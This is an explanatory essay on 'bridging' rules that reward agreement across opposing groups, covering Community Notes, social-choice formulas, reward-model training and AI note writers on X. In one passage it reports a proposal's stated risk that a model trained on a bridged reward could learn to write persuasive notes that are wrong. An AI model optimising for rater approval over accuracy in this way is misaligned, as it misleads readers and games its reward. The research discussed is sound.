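In November 2025, Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out when expanding its own version of Community Notes abroad. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, sent the Board an analysis of a year of X's data. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) found that people across the political spectrum appeared to trust Community Notes. They argued that the features that earned this trust also limited its effect on harmful or polarizing posts.

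The Oversight Board's final opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), accepts that notes could enhance free expression and improve online discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. But it warns that expansion could pose significant human rights risks under repressive governments, in some elections, and during crises and conflicts. The Board was also concerned that coordinated disinformation networks could abuse the system.

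The Oversight Board advised Meta to withhold Community Notes from countries with conflict and high polarization, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. The advice on polarization fits the evidence from X, where notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to pass. The concern about repressive governments, however, would remain even if the algorithm scored every note perfectly.

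VOX-Pol points out that the Board did not decide whether expanding the programme was a good idea, since Meta had asked only which countries to omit. But Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* reports that the Board also warned that, even in the best circumstances, the core design may be unsuited to being a platform's main tool against misinformation.

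## Other ways to reward agreement across groups

Community Notes has to infer the factions before it can reward agreement between them. If raters have declared a party or position, a developer can use a simpler formula. The formulas below start from the share of each group that approves of an item, but they combine those shares differently. The choice matters because, on a balanced panel, the factor model gives an item approved by 100% of one group and 40% of the other the same score as an item approved by 70% of both.

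### Four formulas

Let a_g be the share of group g that approves of an item, and let G be the number of groups. The equal-weight average is

(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_G) / G.

Each group has the same weight whatever its size. If 70 of 100 raters belong to one group and 30 to the other, each member of the smaller group has about 2.3 times the influence of a member of the larger one. A one-point rise in one group's approval offsets a one-point drop in another's.

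The minimum scores an item by its approval in the group that likes it least:

min(a_1, a_2, …, a_G).

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) calls this max-min agreement, because ranking by it puts the item with the highest minimum agreement first.

The product is

a_1 × a_2 × … × a_G.

Polis, an open-source tool for large online deliberations, uses a product of this kind, called group-informed consensus. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software clusters people who vote alike into groups. The product is zero if any group's approval is zero. Otherwise, it rises most when approval increases in the group that approves least. For example, if two groups approve of a statement at rates of 100% and 40%, one more percentage point in the second group adds 0.010 to the product, while one point less in the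 first subtracts 0.004.

Economists call the product of people's utilities Nash welfare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, so Nash welfare favours the response that everyone likes moderately.

Maximum equal approval comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the study behind the PARETO dataset. It selects one response from a set instead of scoring each separately. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response has higher approval on one side without lower approval on the other. If s_1 and s_2 are the two sides' approval scores, the rule selects

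y* = argmin f(s_1(y), s_2(y)), over responses y on the frontier,

where f measures imbalance. Stray and colleagues use the gap |s_1 − s_2|. Without the frontier, a refusal that 10% of each side likes would beat a response with 72% and 70%, because its gap is zero.

Other choices of f include the ratio of the two scores and the negative of the lower one. These and the gap all select the same response if one on the frontier has exactly equal approval from both groups, but a finite set of responses may not contain one. Suppose one response has 80% approval from the first group and 60% from the second, and another has 55% and 70%. Minimising the gap selects the second response, while maximising the lower score selects the first. Stray and colleagues report that other versions of f gave similar results on their data.

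### Four items compared

The table applies these rules to four items. The first group has 70% of the population and the second has 30%. This split affects only the head count.

| Approval in each group | Head count | Equal-weight average | Minimum | Product | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 40% | 82% (1st) | 70% (joint 1st) | 40% (3rd) | 0.40 (2nd) | On the frontier, gap of 60 |
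| 70% / 70% | 70% (2nd) | 70% (joint 1st) | 70% (1st) | 0.49 (1st) | Selected, gap of 0 |
| 95% / 10% | 69.5% (3rd) | 52.5% (4th) | 10% (4th) | 0.095 (4th) | Off the frontier |
| 55% / 55% | 55% (4th) | 55% (3rd) | 55% (2nd) | 0.30 (3rd) | Off the frontier |

Majority vote approves all four items, since more than half the population supports each one. If the groups swapped sizes, the 95/10 item would fail, like the one-sided answer on rent caps.

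The equal-weight average cuts the larger group's influence from 70% to 50%. The 100/40 item loses 12 points and ties with the 70/70 item. The 95/10 item loses 17 points and falls below the 55/55 item, which ranks last by head count.

Under the minimum, the 100/40 item drops to third, below the 55/55 item, because only its 40% counts. The product moves it back above the 55/55 item but not above the 70/70 item, because unanimous approval in one group makes up for part of the shortfall in the other. Suppose everyone in the larger group approves of an item. To beat the 55/55 item, it needs approval from more than 55% of the smaller group under the minimum, just over 30% under the product, more than 10% under the average, and none under a head count.

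Maximum equal approval first removes the 95/10 item, which the 100/40 item beats on both sides, and the 55/55 item, which the 70/70 item beats on both sides. Of the two items left, it selects the 70/70 item because the gap between the sides is smaller. Without the 70/70 item, nothing would beat the 55/55 item on both sides, so it would stay in and win with a gap of zero.

All these rules depend on what counts as a group. Suppose the first group consists of two parties that always agree, and the developer records them as separate groups. The 100/40 item becomes 100/100/40, which averages 80%, while the 70/70 item still averages 70%. The first item's product stays at 0.40, while the second's falls to 0.34. The one-sided item now wins under both rules, although nobody has changed their mind. Splitting the group doesn't change the minimum, but each additional group that disagrees makes a high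 minimum harder to reach.

### The peacebuilders project

Konya and colleagues applied both the minimum and the Community Notes model to the same material. From April to July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society organizations, to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could endorse together. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel held separate dialogues. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. They answered questions on an online platform and voted on a sample of one another's answers, and software predicted the votes they had not cast.

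The team kept answers whose minimum agreement across demographic groups was above a threshold. It also fitted the Community Notes model and kept answers close to a target point with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 2. Unlike X's intercept, the distance to this point directly penalizes an answer for leaning to one side. An answer with an intercept of 0.8 and a factor of 0 is 1.2 from the target. With a factor of 0.5, it would be 1.3 away, the same distance as an answer with an intercept of 0.7 and a factor of 0.

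Both were used because the minimum is fragile when there are many groups. If a developer also divides people by age, gender and religiosity, one low prediction for one subgroup, which may be wrong, can eliminate an answer that bridges the main divide. The factor model would keep that answer because it doesn't use the demographic groups, but it could also keep an answer that a small subgroup really does reject.

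The team pooled the two selections, and a language model condensed them into joint statements for people to review. Konya and colleagues did not publish which rule selected which answers, so the project gives good reason to expect the selections to differ but doesn't show how often they did.

The final vote does allow a comparison, though between the minimum and an equal-weight average. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and ranked the statements. For agreement, the team reported the lowest level in any of the three groups. For the rankings, a first place earned 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on. The team averaged these points within each group and then across groups.

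| Statement | Addressed to | Lowest agreement in any group | Average ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% | 0.88 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | World leaders | 94% | 0.29 |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% | 0.50 |
| Demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% | 0.47 |
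| Recognize both peoples' right of self-determination | Residents | 96% | 0.43 |

Among the demands to world leaders, the demand to include civil society had the highest minimum agreement, but the demand for a ceasefire received three times as many ranking points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the two-point difference in agreement would correspond to about one person. The demand to end the occupation had the lowest minimum agreement of all ten final statements, yet it received more ranking points than the statement on self-determination, which had the highest minimum.

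The formulas explain only part of this, because participants were also answering different questions. Agreement shows what people can accept, rather than what they care about most, which a ranking shows. Konya and colleagues warn that people usually agree more easily on bland or abstract statements, so a rule based only on agreement may favour these. The participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations would accept.

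### The case for bridging on questions of value

The argument for using a bridging rule on value-laden labels has three premises: a widely used system needs the trust of people on every side, approval from opposing factions is evidence of that trust, and the number of people on each side should not by itself settle a contested question of value. If all three are right, a label should reward approval across factions.

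Stray and colleagues defend the claim about trust by drawing on research on conflict and mediation. They argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep a source legitimate in the eyes of both sides. They think one AI information source that everybody trusts is better than several that hostile groups trust separately. They do not want every AI system to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for building some for advocacy. They also note that mediators with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective, so balance is not the only way to earn trust.

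Approval is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of trust. In the PARETO survey, people's answers about approval, fairness and bias were closely related. But they did not know which model had written each response, and trust also depends on who made the system and how it behaves over time.

The claim that groups should have equal weight regardless of size is the most controversial. Part of its appeal is practical, since the sizes of the factions on a panel may reflect only how the developer recruited it. But if the panel is perfectly representative, giving equal weight to two groups of different sizes makes each person in the larger group count for less, and one can reasonably object to that on democratic grounds.

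Stray and colleagues appeal to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. This does not clearly favour giving groups equal weight. Someone behind the veil who knows that 70% of people are in the larger group has a 70% chance of being in it, and therefore an 82% chance of approving of the 100/40 item and a 70% chance of approving of the 70/70 item. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to argue for averaging over individuals. The veil supports bridging only if people behind it also don't know the sizes of the groups, or if they care mostly about avoiding the worst position.

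Their use of John Stuart Mill provides a better argument. Mill held that people should engage with opposing views in their most plausible and persuasive form. If only the larger faction accepts a response, the response has probably failed to present the smaller faction's view in that form, however large the majority. This supports bridging much more as a test of how a response treats a dispute than as a way to decide who is right.

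### A veto for a small faction

When group scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, a group with 5% of the population can reduce any item's score to zero by rejecting the item unanimously. Every recognized group has this veto, so adding groups to protect minorities also increases the number of vetoes.

One remedy is to make a faction's veto proportional to its size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group and uses votes to choose among them. The machine's voting rule can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. The paper proposes choosing instead from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core is the set of items that no coalition can block, and it always contains at least one item. A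 coalition with a share t of the voters can block an item if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the alternatives to it, so a coalition of 30% must agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better.

Suppose the four items from the table are the only alternatives. The people in the smaller group who reject the 95/10 item are 27% of the population, so they can block it if they all prefer more than 73% of the alternatives to it. They meet that threshold if they all prefer the other three items, which are 75% of the alternatives. Those in the smaller group who reject the 100/40 item are only 18% of the population. They would need to prefer more than 82% of the alternatives, so they can't block it even if they all prefer the other three. The veto therefore removes the most one-sided item without giving the smaller group control over the rest.

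The result depends on the set of alternatives. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Even a small minority can block the insults, since it prefers almost all the other alternatives. But whoever supplies the alternatives could add many terrible ones, and the minority would use up its veto on those instead of the insults.

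A proportional veto alone can also let unpopular items through. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which people can't help block an item they approve of. One test used 319 ethical prompts, each with four AI responses that raters had ranked and could flag as unacceptable. On 50 prompts, a simple majority threshold accepted a response that a minority could have blocked with its proportional veto. On 52, the proportional veto accepted a response with less than majority approval.

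Their compromise compares the size of the blocking coalition with the number of people who approve of the item, instead of with the whole population. A coalition of 10% is then guaranteed the power to block about 11% of the alternatives, and a coalition of 30% can block about 43%. This rule made neither kind of error on any of the 319 prompts. That is a good answer to the objection about vetoes, but the rule requires rankings as well as approvals.

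### Agreement at a third group's expense

Opposing factions can agree on something that harms people outside both. For most of the nineteenth century, rival parties in Britain and the United States broadly agreed that women should not vote, and a rule based only on party voters' ratings would have scored this view highly. Andreou and Sirivianos describe cross-partisan support as a way to prevent capture by a single ideological group, but it does not protect against two groups that want the same thing.

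Counting the third group separately would include its views, but someone has to notice the group first. If an item has 70% approval in two factions and none in a third group, including the third group lowers the minimum and product of the approval rates to zero, but lowers their equal-weight average only to 47%. Konya and colleagues treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate side because a simple division into Israelis and Palestinians would have risked marginalizing them.

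The proportional veto core does not need a list of groups, since any set of voters who agree can form a coalition. However, a group with 10% of the voters can block an item only if the group prefers more than 90% of the alternatives to it. In the earlier example, the four wheelchair users among 40 raters could block the note about rent caps only if they ranked it close to last among the available notes. People who are not on the panel, such as children, can't block anything. To protect them, a developer needs fixed rules that do not depend on the raters' approval.

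### Agreement is not truth

Raters from every faction can share a false belief or reject a true statement. Stray and colleagues therefore limit their definition to questions of value. They would ask whether people favour a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing. On a factual question, a developer should check the evidence rather than look for the answer both sides find most acceptable.

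In practice, opinions are hard to separate from factual beliefs. Opinions about a carbon tax, for example, depend partly on beliefs about the climate. A response could win approval from both sides by leaving out a fact that one of them dislikes, and the label would then reward the omission. Checking responses for accuracy before raters see them would help, but such checks often miss omissions.

Agreement across groups does not prove that a response is morally right. A bridging label shows that people with opposing values accept the response, which is useful to know even if both sides are wrong. Majority labels have the same limitation, and it becomes a serious problem only if a developer treats the label as a measure of what is right and trains a model to defend it.

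### What raters gain by exaggerating

Suppose half of the smaller group's members who approve of the 70/70 item prefer the 55/55 item. If they mark the 70/70 item as unacceptable, its approval in their group falls from 70% to 35%. It then loses to the 55/55 item under the equal-weight average (52.5% to 55%), the minimum (35% to 55%), the product (0.245 to 0.3025) and maximum equal approval. These people are only 10.5% of the population, and the 70/70 item would still win under a head count (59.5% to 55%).

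Bridging rules are more vulnerable to dishonest voting because they give a small group's members more influence. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if any rule picks one winner from three or more possible winners, and voters can rank the options in any order, then either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Majority vote avoids this problem only when there are two options.

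The factor model removes some exaggeration because it subtracts each rater's leniency, so a rater who rejects everything gains little. It cannot identify a rater who exaggerates only about a few important items. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest and leave the study of incentives under their rules to future work. A paid panel that doesn't know how its labels will affect a model has less reason to exaggerate than volunteers on a public website.

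### Which fairness conditions the rules meet

Dong and colleagues prove that the only rules that meet four conditions are those that accept an item when a fixed share of raters approves it. Swapping the raters' identities must not change the result. Two items that everyone values equally must get the same verdict. An extra approval must never turn acceptance into rejection. The verdict on an item must depend only on opinions of that item.

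Majority vote is such a rule, and it does not let a minority block anything. Any bridging rule that does more than set a fixed threshold must therefore break at least one of the conditions. The table compares majority vote, a threshold on the minimum or the product across declared groups, and the core formula of Community Notes.

| Condition | Majority vote | Minimum or product | Community Notes formula |
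|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping raters' identities changes nothing | Yes | Only within a group | Yes |
| Only ratings of the item affect its verdict | Yes | Yes | No |
| An extra approval never lowers the score | Yes | Yes | No |
| A minority can be sure of blocking an item | No | Yes, if it is a declared group | No |

The Community Notes formula breaks the second condition in the table because each rater's factor depends on ratings of other notes. It can also break the third when all the raters are on one side. Suppose nine mild raters with a factor of 0.3 and one strong partisan with a factor of 1 rate a note, with μ at 0.2, rater intercepts at zero and the 2022 penalties. The note scores 0.71 if the nine approve and the partisan rejects it, but 0.56 if all ten approve. The partisan's approval suggests that the note appeals most to strong partisans on that side, so the model attributes more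 of its support to faction. This is statistically reasonable, but it is hard to explain to a rater why their approval lowered the note's score.

Standard methods for training reward models implicitly apply voting rules. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. If the developer first reduces each comparison to a majority label, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which scores each response by how many other responses it beats by majority vote.

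Borda scores depend on how many people hold each view, so a majority's first choice can beat a compromise, although Borda has a reputation for choosing compromises and critics complain that it favours bland options. Suppose 70% of people rank a one-sided answer first, an even-handed one second and the opposite side's answer last, while 30% have the reverse order. The three answers score 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, so the larger faction's first choice wins.

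Another basic condition is unanimity, which requires a response to score higher than another if everyone prefers it. The Borda ranking meets this condition. The equal-weight average and maximum equal approval also meet it if every group's approval is higher for the preferred response. A real reward model can still violate unanimity because it scores all responses with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference to fit other comparisons better. No aggregation rule can guarantee that the trained model will preserve the rule's results.

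Comparisons can also conflict with each other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry could reproduce these shares only if each response scored ln 2, or about 0.69, above the next one around the circle, which is impossible. Bridging does not solve this. If each faction is split equally among the same three rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB), the factions agree on every comparison and the cycle remains. Scoring each response by its approval avoids the cycle only because people aren't asked to compare responses.

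The data also limit which rules a developer can use. When raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two factions with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person contributes only one comparison, no method can tell these cases apart, so none can favour the response with broader appeal. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough. A developer who wants to use a bridging rule therefore has to record which rater gave each judgment, or at least which group the rater belonged to.

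## Applying the method to labels on AI model outputs

A developer who records which rater gave each judgment still needs different raters to judge the same outputs. Community Notes can separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side because many people rate the same note, and those people have also rated other notes in common. Developers who collect data for reward models often spread a fixed budget over as many responses as possible, so each comparison gets only a few labels, and often just one.

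### How much the judgments need to overlap

A single label can't show whether a response is better or just suits the rater's side, so the model's regularization penalties would determine how the preference is split between the two. The filtered Birdwatch pilot had about six ratings for every number the model estimated. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 response pairs. The model must estimate two numbers for each pair, the gap in general appeal and the gap in appeal to one side. That leaves two judgments per number, and fewer once the raters' own factors are counted.

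PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and language models, has many judgments per rater but little overlap between raters. Its 1,500 participants, each with a stable identifier, scored responses from 0 to 100. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used 26,876 preference pairs from the 1,391 participants with complete demographic details, or about 19 pairs each. That is enough for a rough estimate of each person's leanings, and the demographic details could define declared factions. But participants held their own conversations, so a response normally has a score from only one person. PRISM alone can't show whether a response that pleased one participant would also have pleased someone with opposing leanings.

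Community Alignment, a newer dataset, contains preferences in several languages from representative samples of people. Raj notes that it uses negatively correlated candidate responses, which should differ more than ordinary samples from one model. This helps reveal differences in preference, but bridging also requires enough people from each side to judge the same pair.

### From ratings to comparisons

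Community Notes asks people to rate one note at a time, while most reward models learn from choices between two responses. The following version of the equation for comparisons is an illustrative adaptation, not a formula that X uses. Suppose rater u's opinion of response y is

v_u(y) = μ + i_u + q(y) + f_u·g(y),

where q(y) is the response's general appeal and g(y) is its appeal to one side. These correspond to the item intercept and the item's factor. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between a rater's opinions of two responses. The terms μ and i_u are the same in both opinions, so they cancel:

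P(u prefers y to y′) = σ(q(y) − q(y′) + f_u·(g(y) − g(y′))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The bridged score is q.

A rater's leniency cancels out when two responses are compared, because a generous rater raises both scores by the same amount. Raj found a similar effect in PRISM after adjusting the reward model's predictions to each participant's use of the 0–100 scale. This reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.6% compared with a single adjustment for everyone. But the share of pairs that the model put in the right order stayed at 68.3%, because shifting or stretching one person's scale doesn't change which response scores higher on it.

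The table applies the formula to three pairs of answers about rent caps. In a large panel, 70% of raters support caps (f = +1) and 30% oppose them (f = −1). If p is the share of a side that prefers the first answer, that side's log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). With the factors fixed and no penalties, the first answer's lead in q is the average of the two sides' log-odds.

| Supporters who prefer the first answer | Opponents who prefer it | Whole panel | First answer's lead in q |
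|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 3% | 58% | −1.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 99% | 20% | 75% | 1.6 |

In the first pair, a majority label would train the model towards an answer that almost all opponents of caps reject, while the bridged score favours the other answer. The third pair shows a weakness in the method, because four fifths of the opponents prefer the second answer, yet the first has a larger lead than the answer that 60% of each side preferred.

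This weakness is worse here than in the original formula because log-odds, unlike approval rates, have no upper limit. An answer preferred by 99% of supporters and 2% of opponents would still lead by 0.35. Penalties would shrink such extreme values, but a developer who wants support from both sides should predict each side's preference separately and use the lower prediction.

The result here also depends on where the model places zero. If zero is at the average rater instead of midway between the sides, the second answer's lead of 1.0 in the first pair almost disappears. With declared factions, the developer can fix zero at the midpoint.

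Comparisons also provide no absolute standard. A poor response can win because the alternative was worse, and adding the same number to every q leaves the probabilities unchanged, so there is no equivalent of the 0.40 threshold. The developer could add a baseline by also asking raters whether each response is acceptable.

### Recruiting the panel

People on X choose what to rate and when. This complicated the comparison of human and AI notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), which tested an AI note writer on the live platform. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note appeared. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22. To compare them fairly, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 of 108,169 ratings.

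A developer with a paid panel can create this overlap from the start by having equal numbers of raters from each side judge the same responses, in random order and without seeing earlier verdicts. This removes much of the self-selection that the Community Notes formula corrects. As shown earlier, the formula ranks responses from a balanced panel in nearly the same order as a plain average of the two sides' approval rates. Factorization is still useful for finding divisions among raters that nobody thought to ask about, and for correcting leniency when raters give scores instead of comparisons.

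The model can estimate a new rater's factor only after that person has rated some items that others have also rated. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked every survey participant to rate the same ten notes on US politics, chosen because they had divided earlier raters most sharply. They used the answers to estimate each participant's factor on X's existing scale. A developer could similarly have every rater start by labeling the same set of divisive AI responses.

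Having many people judge the same comparison leaves fewer judgments for other comparisons. Suppose ten people from each side judge each of 1,000 comparisons, and each person judges 50. The developer needs 400 people and 20,000 judgments, enough to cover 20,000 comparisons once each. Ten raters per side still give only a rough estimate of that side's preference. If 70% of a side would prefer a response, the share who prefer it in a sample of ten has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A sensible compromise is to collect overlapping judgments on contested prompts and single labels on prompts where people's values hardly affect their choice.

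### Answers that are not stable preferences

A balanced panel can still give unreliable answers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask whether raters' answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no settled opinion but answered anyway.

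People can also form a preference on the spot, so their choice depends on the wording or on which response they see first. Or they may understand the question differently, with one rater taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the consistency of people's answers in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that majority labels can depend on inconsistent raters. It does not prove that the new verdicts are right, since removing people also changes whose values the panel represents.

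Bridging does not correct for random answers, which can make a one-sided response look more widely acceptable. Suppose 90% of one side and 10% of the other would approve of a response, but 40% of the people on each side answer at random. The observed approval rates become 74% and 26%, so the lower rate rises from 10% to 26% even though nobody on the second side has changed their mind. For a response that 70% of each side would approve, the observed rate on each side falls to 62%.

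A larger panel would measure these distorted rates more precisely but wouldn't correct them. Factorization has a related problem, because it tends to place raters who answer at random near zero, where they look like moderates. Lowering the weight of raters who don't respond to quality would help with random answers. It would help less if the same wording influences many raters, since their answers would agree with one another.

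Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into data collection. A developer can repeat some items in a later session, reword others and randomize the order. These checks catch many unstable answers, but they miss a rater who consistently understands "helpful" in an unintended way. Finding such a rater requires other methods, such as asking raters how they understood the question.

### Prompts without an agreed answer

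Some disagreements will remain after all these checks. X can leave a disputed note at "Needs More Ratings" and show the post without it. A chatbot has no equivalent option, because it has to respond to the user somehow, and raters can dislike even a refusal.

The simplest option is to drop these items from the training data. Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering out or downweighting high-disagreement items as current practice. This avoids teaching the reward model that one side's answer is correct, but the model will still have to score responses to contested questions later. It will have to extrapolate from uncontested ones, and its scores may not be balanced.

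A developer can instead train on the uncertainty. If the sides split evenly over two one-sided answers, the target can be a 50% chance that each is preferred, which gives them equal rewards. Small differences in length or tone may then decide which answer the language model learns to give. Predicting a spread of scores, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, keeps more information. The developer could subtract part of the spread from the reward, so that a response with moderate support everywhere beats one that some people love and others hate. The spread should measure disagreement among people, though, and not just uncertainty from a lack of data.

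A third option is to accept several answers. For a question about rent caps, the developer could reward a good case for caps and a good case against them equally, and train the model to offer both or ask which the user wants. This suits questions where no single answer can satisfy everyone. But if the model guesses each user's side and gives the matching answer, every faction may approve of the answers while hearing only its own view.

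Before choosing any of these, a developer should check whether the problem lies in the responses. If raters saw only an answer for caps and an answer against them, a different answer might still satisfy both sides. Writing more candidates may produce one that does. *Supernotes* takes this approach.

### Predicting the score of a new response

During training, the language model writes responses that nobody has rated, so the reward model has to predict q and g from the text. In one design, the reward model takes the prompt and response and outputs both numbers. The developer trains it on individual choices, using each rater's factor in the pairwise formula, and then rewards the language model for q alone. In another design, a predictor estimates how each of many raters would judge the response, and an aggregation rule combines the predictions. This takes more computing, but the developer can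 change the rule without retraining the predictor.

Predicting from text also reduces the need for raters to judge the same responses. Even if thousands of people judge different responses, the model can still learn that one side tends to dislike certain arguments, which makes data like PRISM's more useful. The developer still needs some responses that many people from both sides have judged, to test whether the predicted scores are right.

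### How *Supernotes* works

De and colleagues built a system of the second kind for Community Notes. At the time, 91% of posts with proposed notes had none that had reached helpful status. The system combines the unpublished notes on a post into one that people with different views might accept.

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, first writes 100 candidate notes from different selections of the existing notes. A neural network then predicts how individual raters would judge each candidate. Its inputs are numerical representations of the post and the note, plus the rater's factor and intercept, and it outputs the probabilities of "Helpful", "Somewhat helpful" and "Not helpful" ratings. De and colleagues trained the network on the earlier part of a set of 2.1 million real ratings and tested it on the latest part, where its AUROC was 0.85.

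To score a candidate, the system draws a random jury of past raters and samples a rating for each juror from the predicted probabilities. Always using the most likely rating would produce too many "Helpful" votes. Sampling reduced the average error in the final scores from 0.16 to 0.09. The system then keeps the jurors' values fixed and calculates the intercept and factor that best fit their simulated ratings. It discards candidates that are argumentative or speculative, add new links, or exceed 280 characters, and selects the remaining candidate with the highest intercept.

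On posts left out of training, the simulated jury's favourite note was also the real raters' favourite 70% of the time, almost twice the rate expected by chance. The figure fell to 49% for posts with more than three notes. Choosing among 100 similar candidates is probably even harder.

De and colleagues then recruited 42 US adults, split equally between left and right, to compare the system's notes with the best existing ones on 100 posts. Without knowing which was which, participants preferred the system's note 75.2% of the time. X's algorithm gave the system's notes an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing ones.

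De and colleagues included only favourable cases, which were posts where their own model predicted that the new note would score above 0.40 and beat the best existing note. The result therefore shows that the system works on such posts, but not how often it could help across all posts.

In a follow-up, 20 participants preferred the selected note to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. The simulated jury therefore improved the choice, but the comparison doesn't show that bridging was responsible. Selecting the candidate with the highest average predicted rating might have worked just as well, and De and colleagues did not report testing that alternative with people.

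### Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback

*Supernotes* uses the predicted score to choose among finished texts and leaves the writing model unchanged. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such a score to train the writing model, which it calls Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model would predict ratings from different kinds of users and combine them into an expected note intercept. The language model would learn to write notes with higher expected intercepts. People would still rate every note before it could appear.

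Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed this method but did not train a model for it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which learns from citations and doesn't involve bridging.

Li and colleagues describe four risks without measuring them. The model could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. It could settle on one bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Human writers might lose interest if machines write most of the notes, and raters might not keep up with the volume. To partly address the blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. They also suggest having two AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters spot errors.

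### AI note writers on X

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Developers can submit notes automatically, but X sets a daily limit based on each writer's hit rate, which depends on how human raters judge its notes. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all notes that count towards the rate. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Developers therefore have a reason to optimize for the bridging score even if they never train a model on it.

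The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Of the systems in use, it is the closest to the 2025 proposal. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues write that the training uses information about what people previously found helpful. That description fits a bridged reward, but also simpler methods such as imitating published notes.

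The rest of the system selects posts and filters drafts. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and another predicts whether a draft will become helpful. After a note is submitted, a third model checks its real ratings, grouped by the raters' factors, every minute and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to succeed. It can do this after as few as three ratings.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while receiving only 22% of the ratings. These are good results, but they come from the company that runs the system, and they depend on the choice of posts and the early deletions as well as the writing. Miller and colleagues say their comparison of writing techniques is limited, so the figures don't show how much CN Grok's training contributed.

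Outside evaluations of AI-written notes are mixed. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a report from the US think tank R Street, covers 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 18.0% reached helpful status, more than twice the rate for human notes. Among notes that went through a full review, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Columbia Journalism Review found that AI notes were not obviously better or worse than human notes, and that quality varied from bot to bot.

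The choice of posts may explain much of the gap in R Street's first comparison. AI writers receive posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading, while people can write notes on any post. Li and Bakker compared human and AI notes on flagged posts that their own AI writer had chosen. On these posts, 18.02% of the human notes and 13.07% of their AI writer's notes reached helpful status. The human rate was almost exactly the rate R Street found for AI notes.

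Li and Bakker's AI notes were at a disadvantage because they came later and received fewer ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. They produced the AI notes by giving existing language models detailed instructions, without training the models on a bridged reward.

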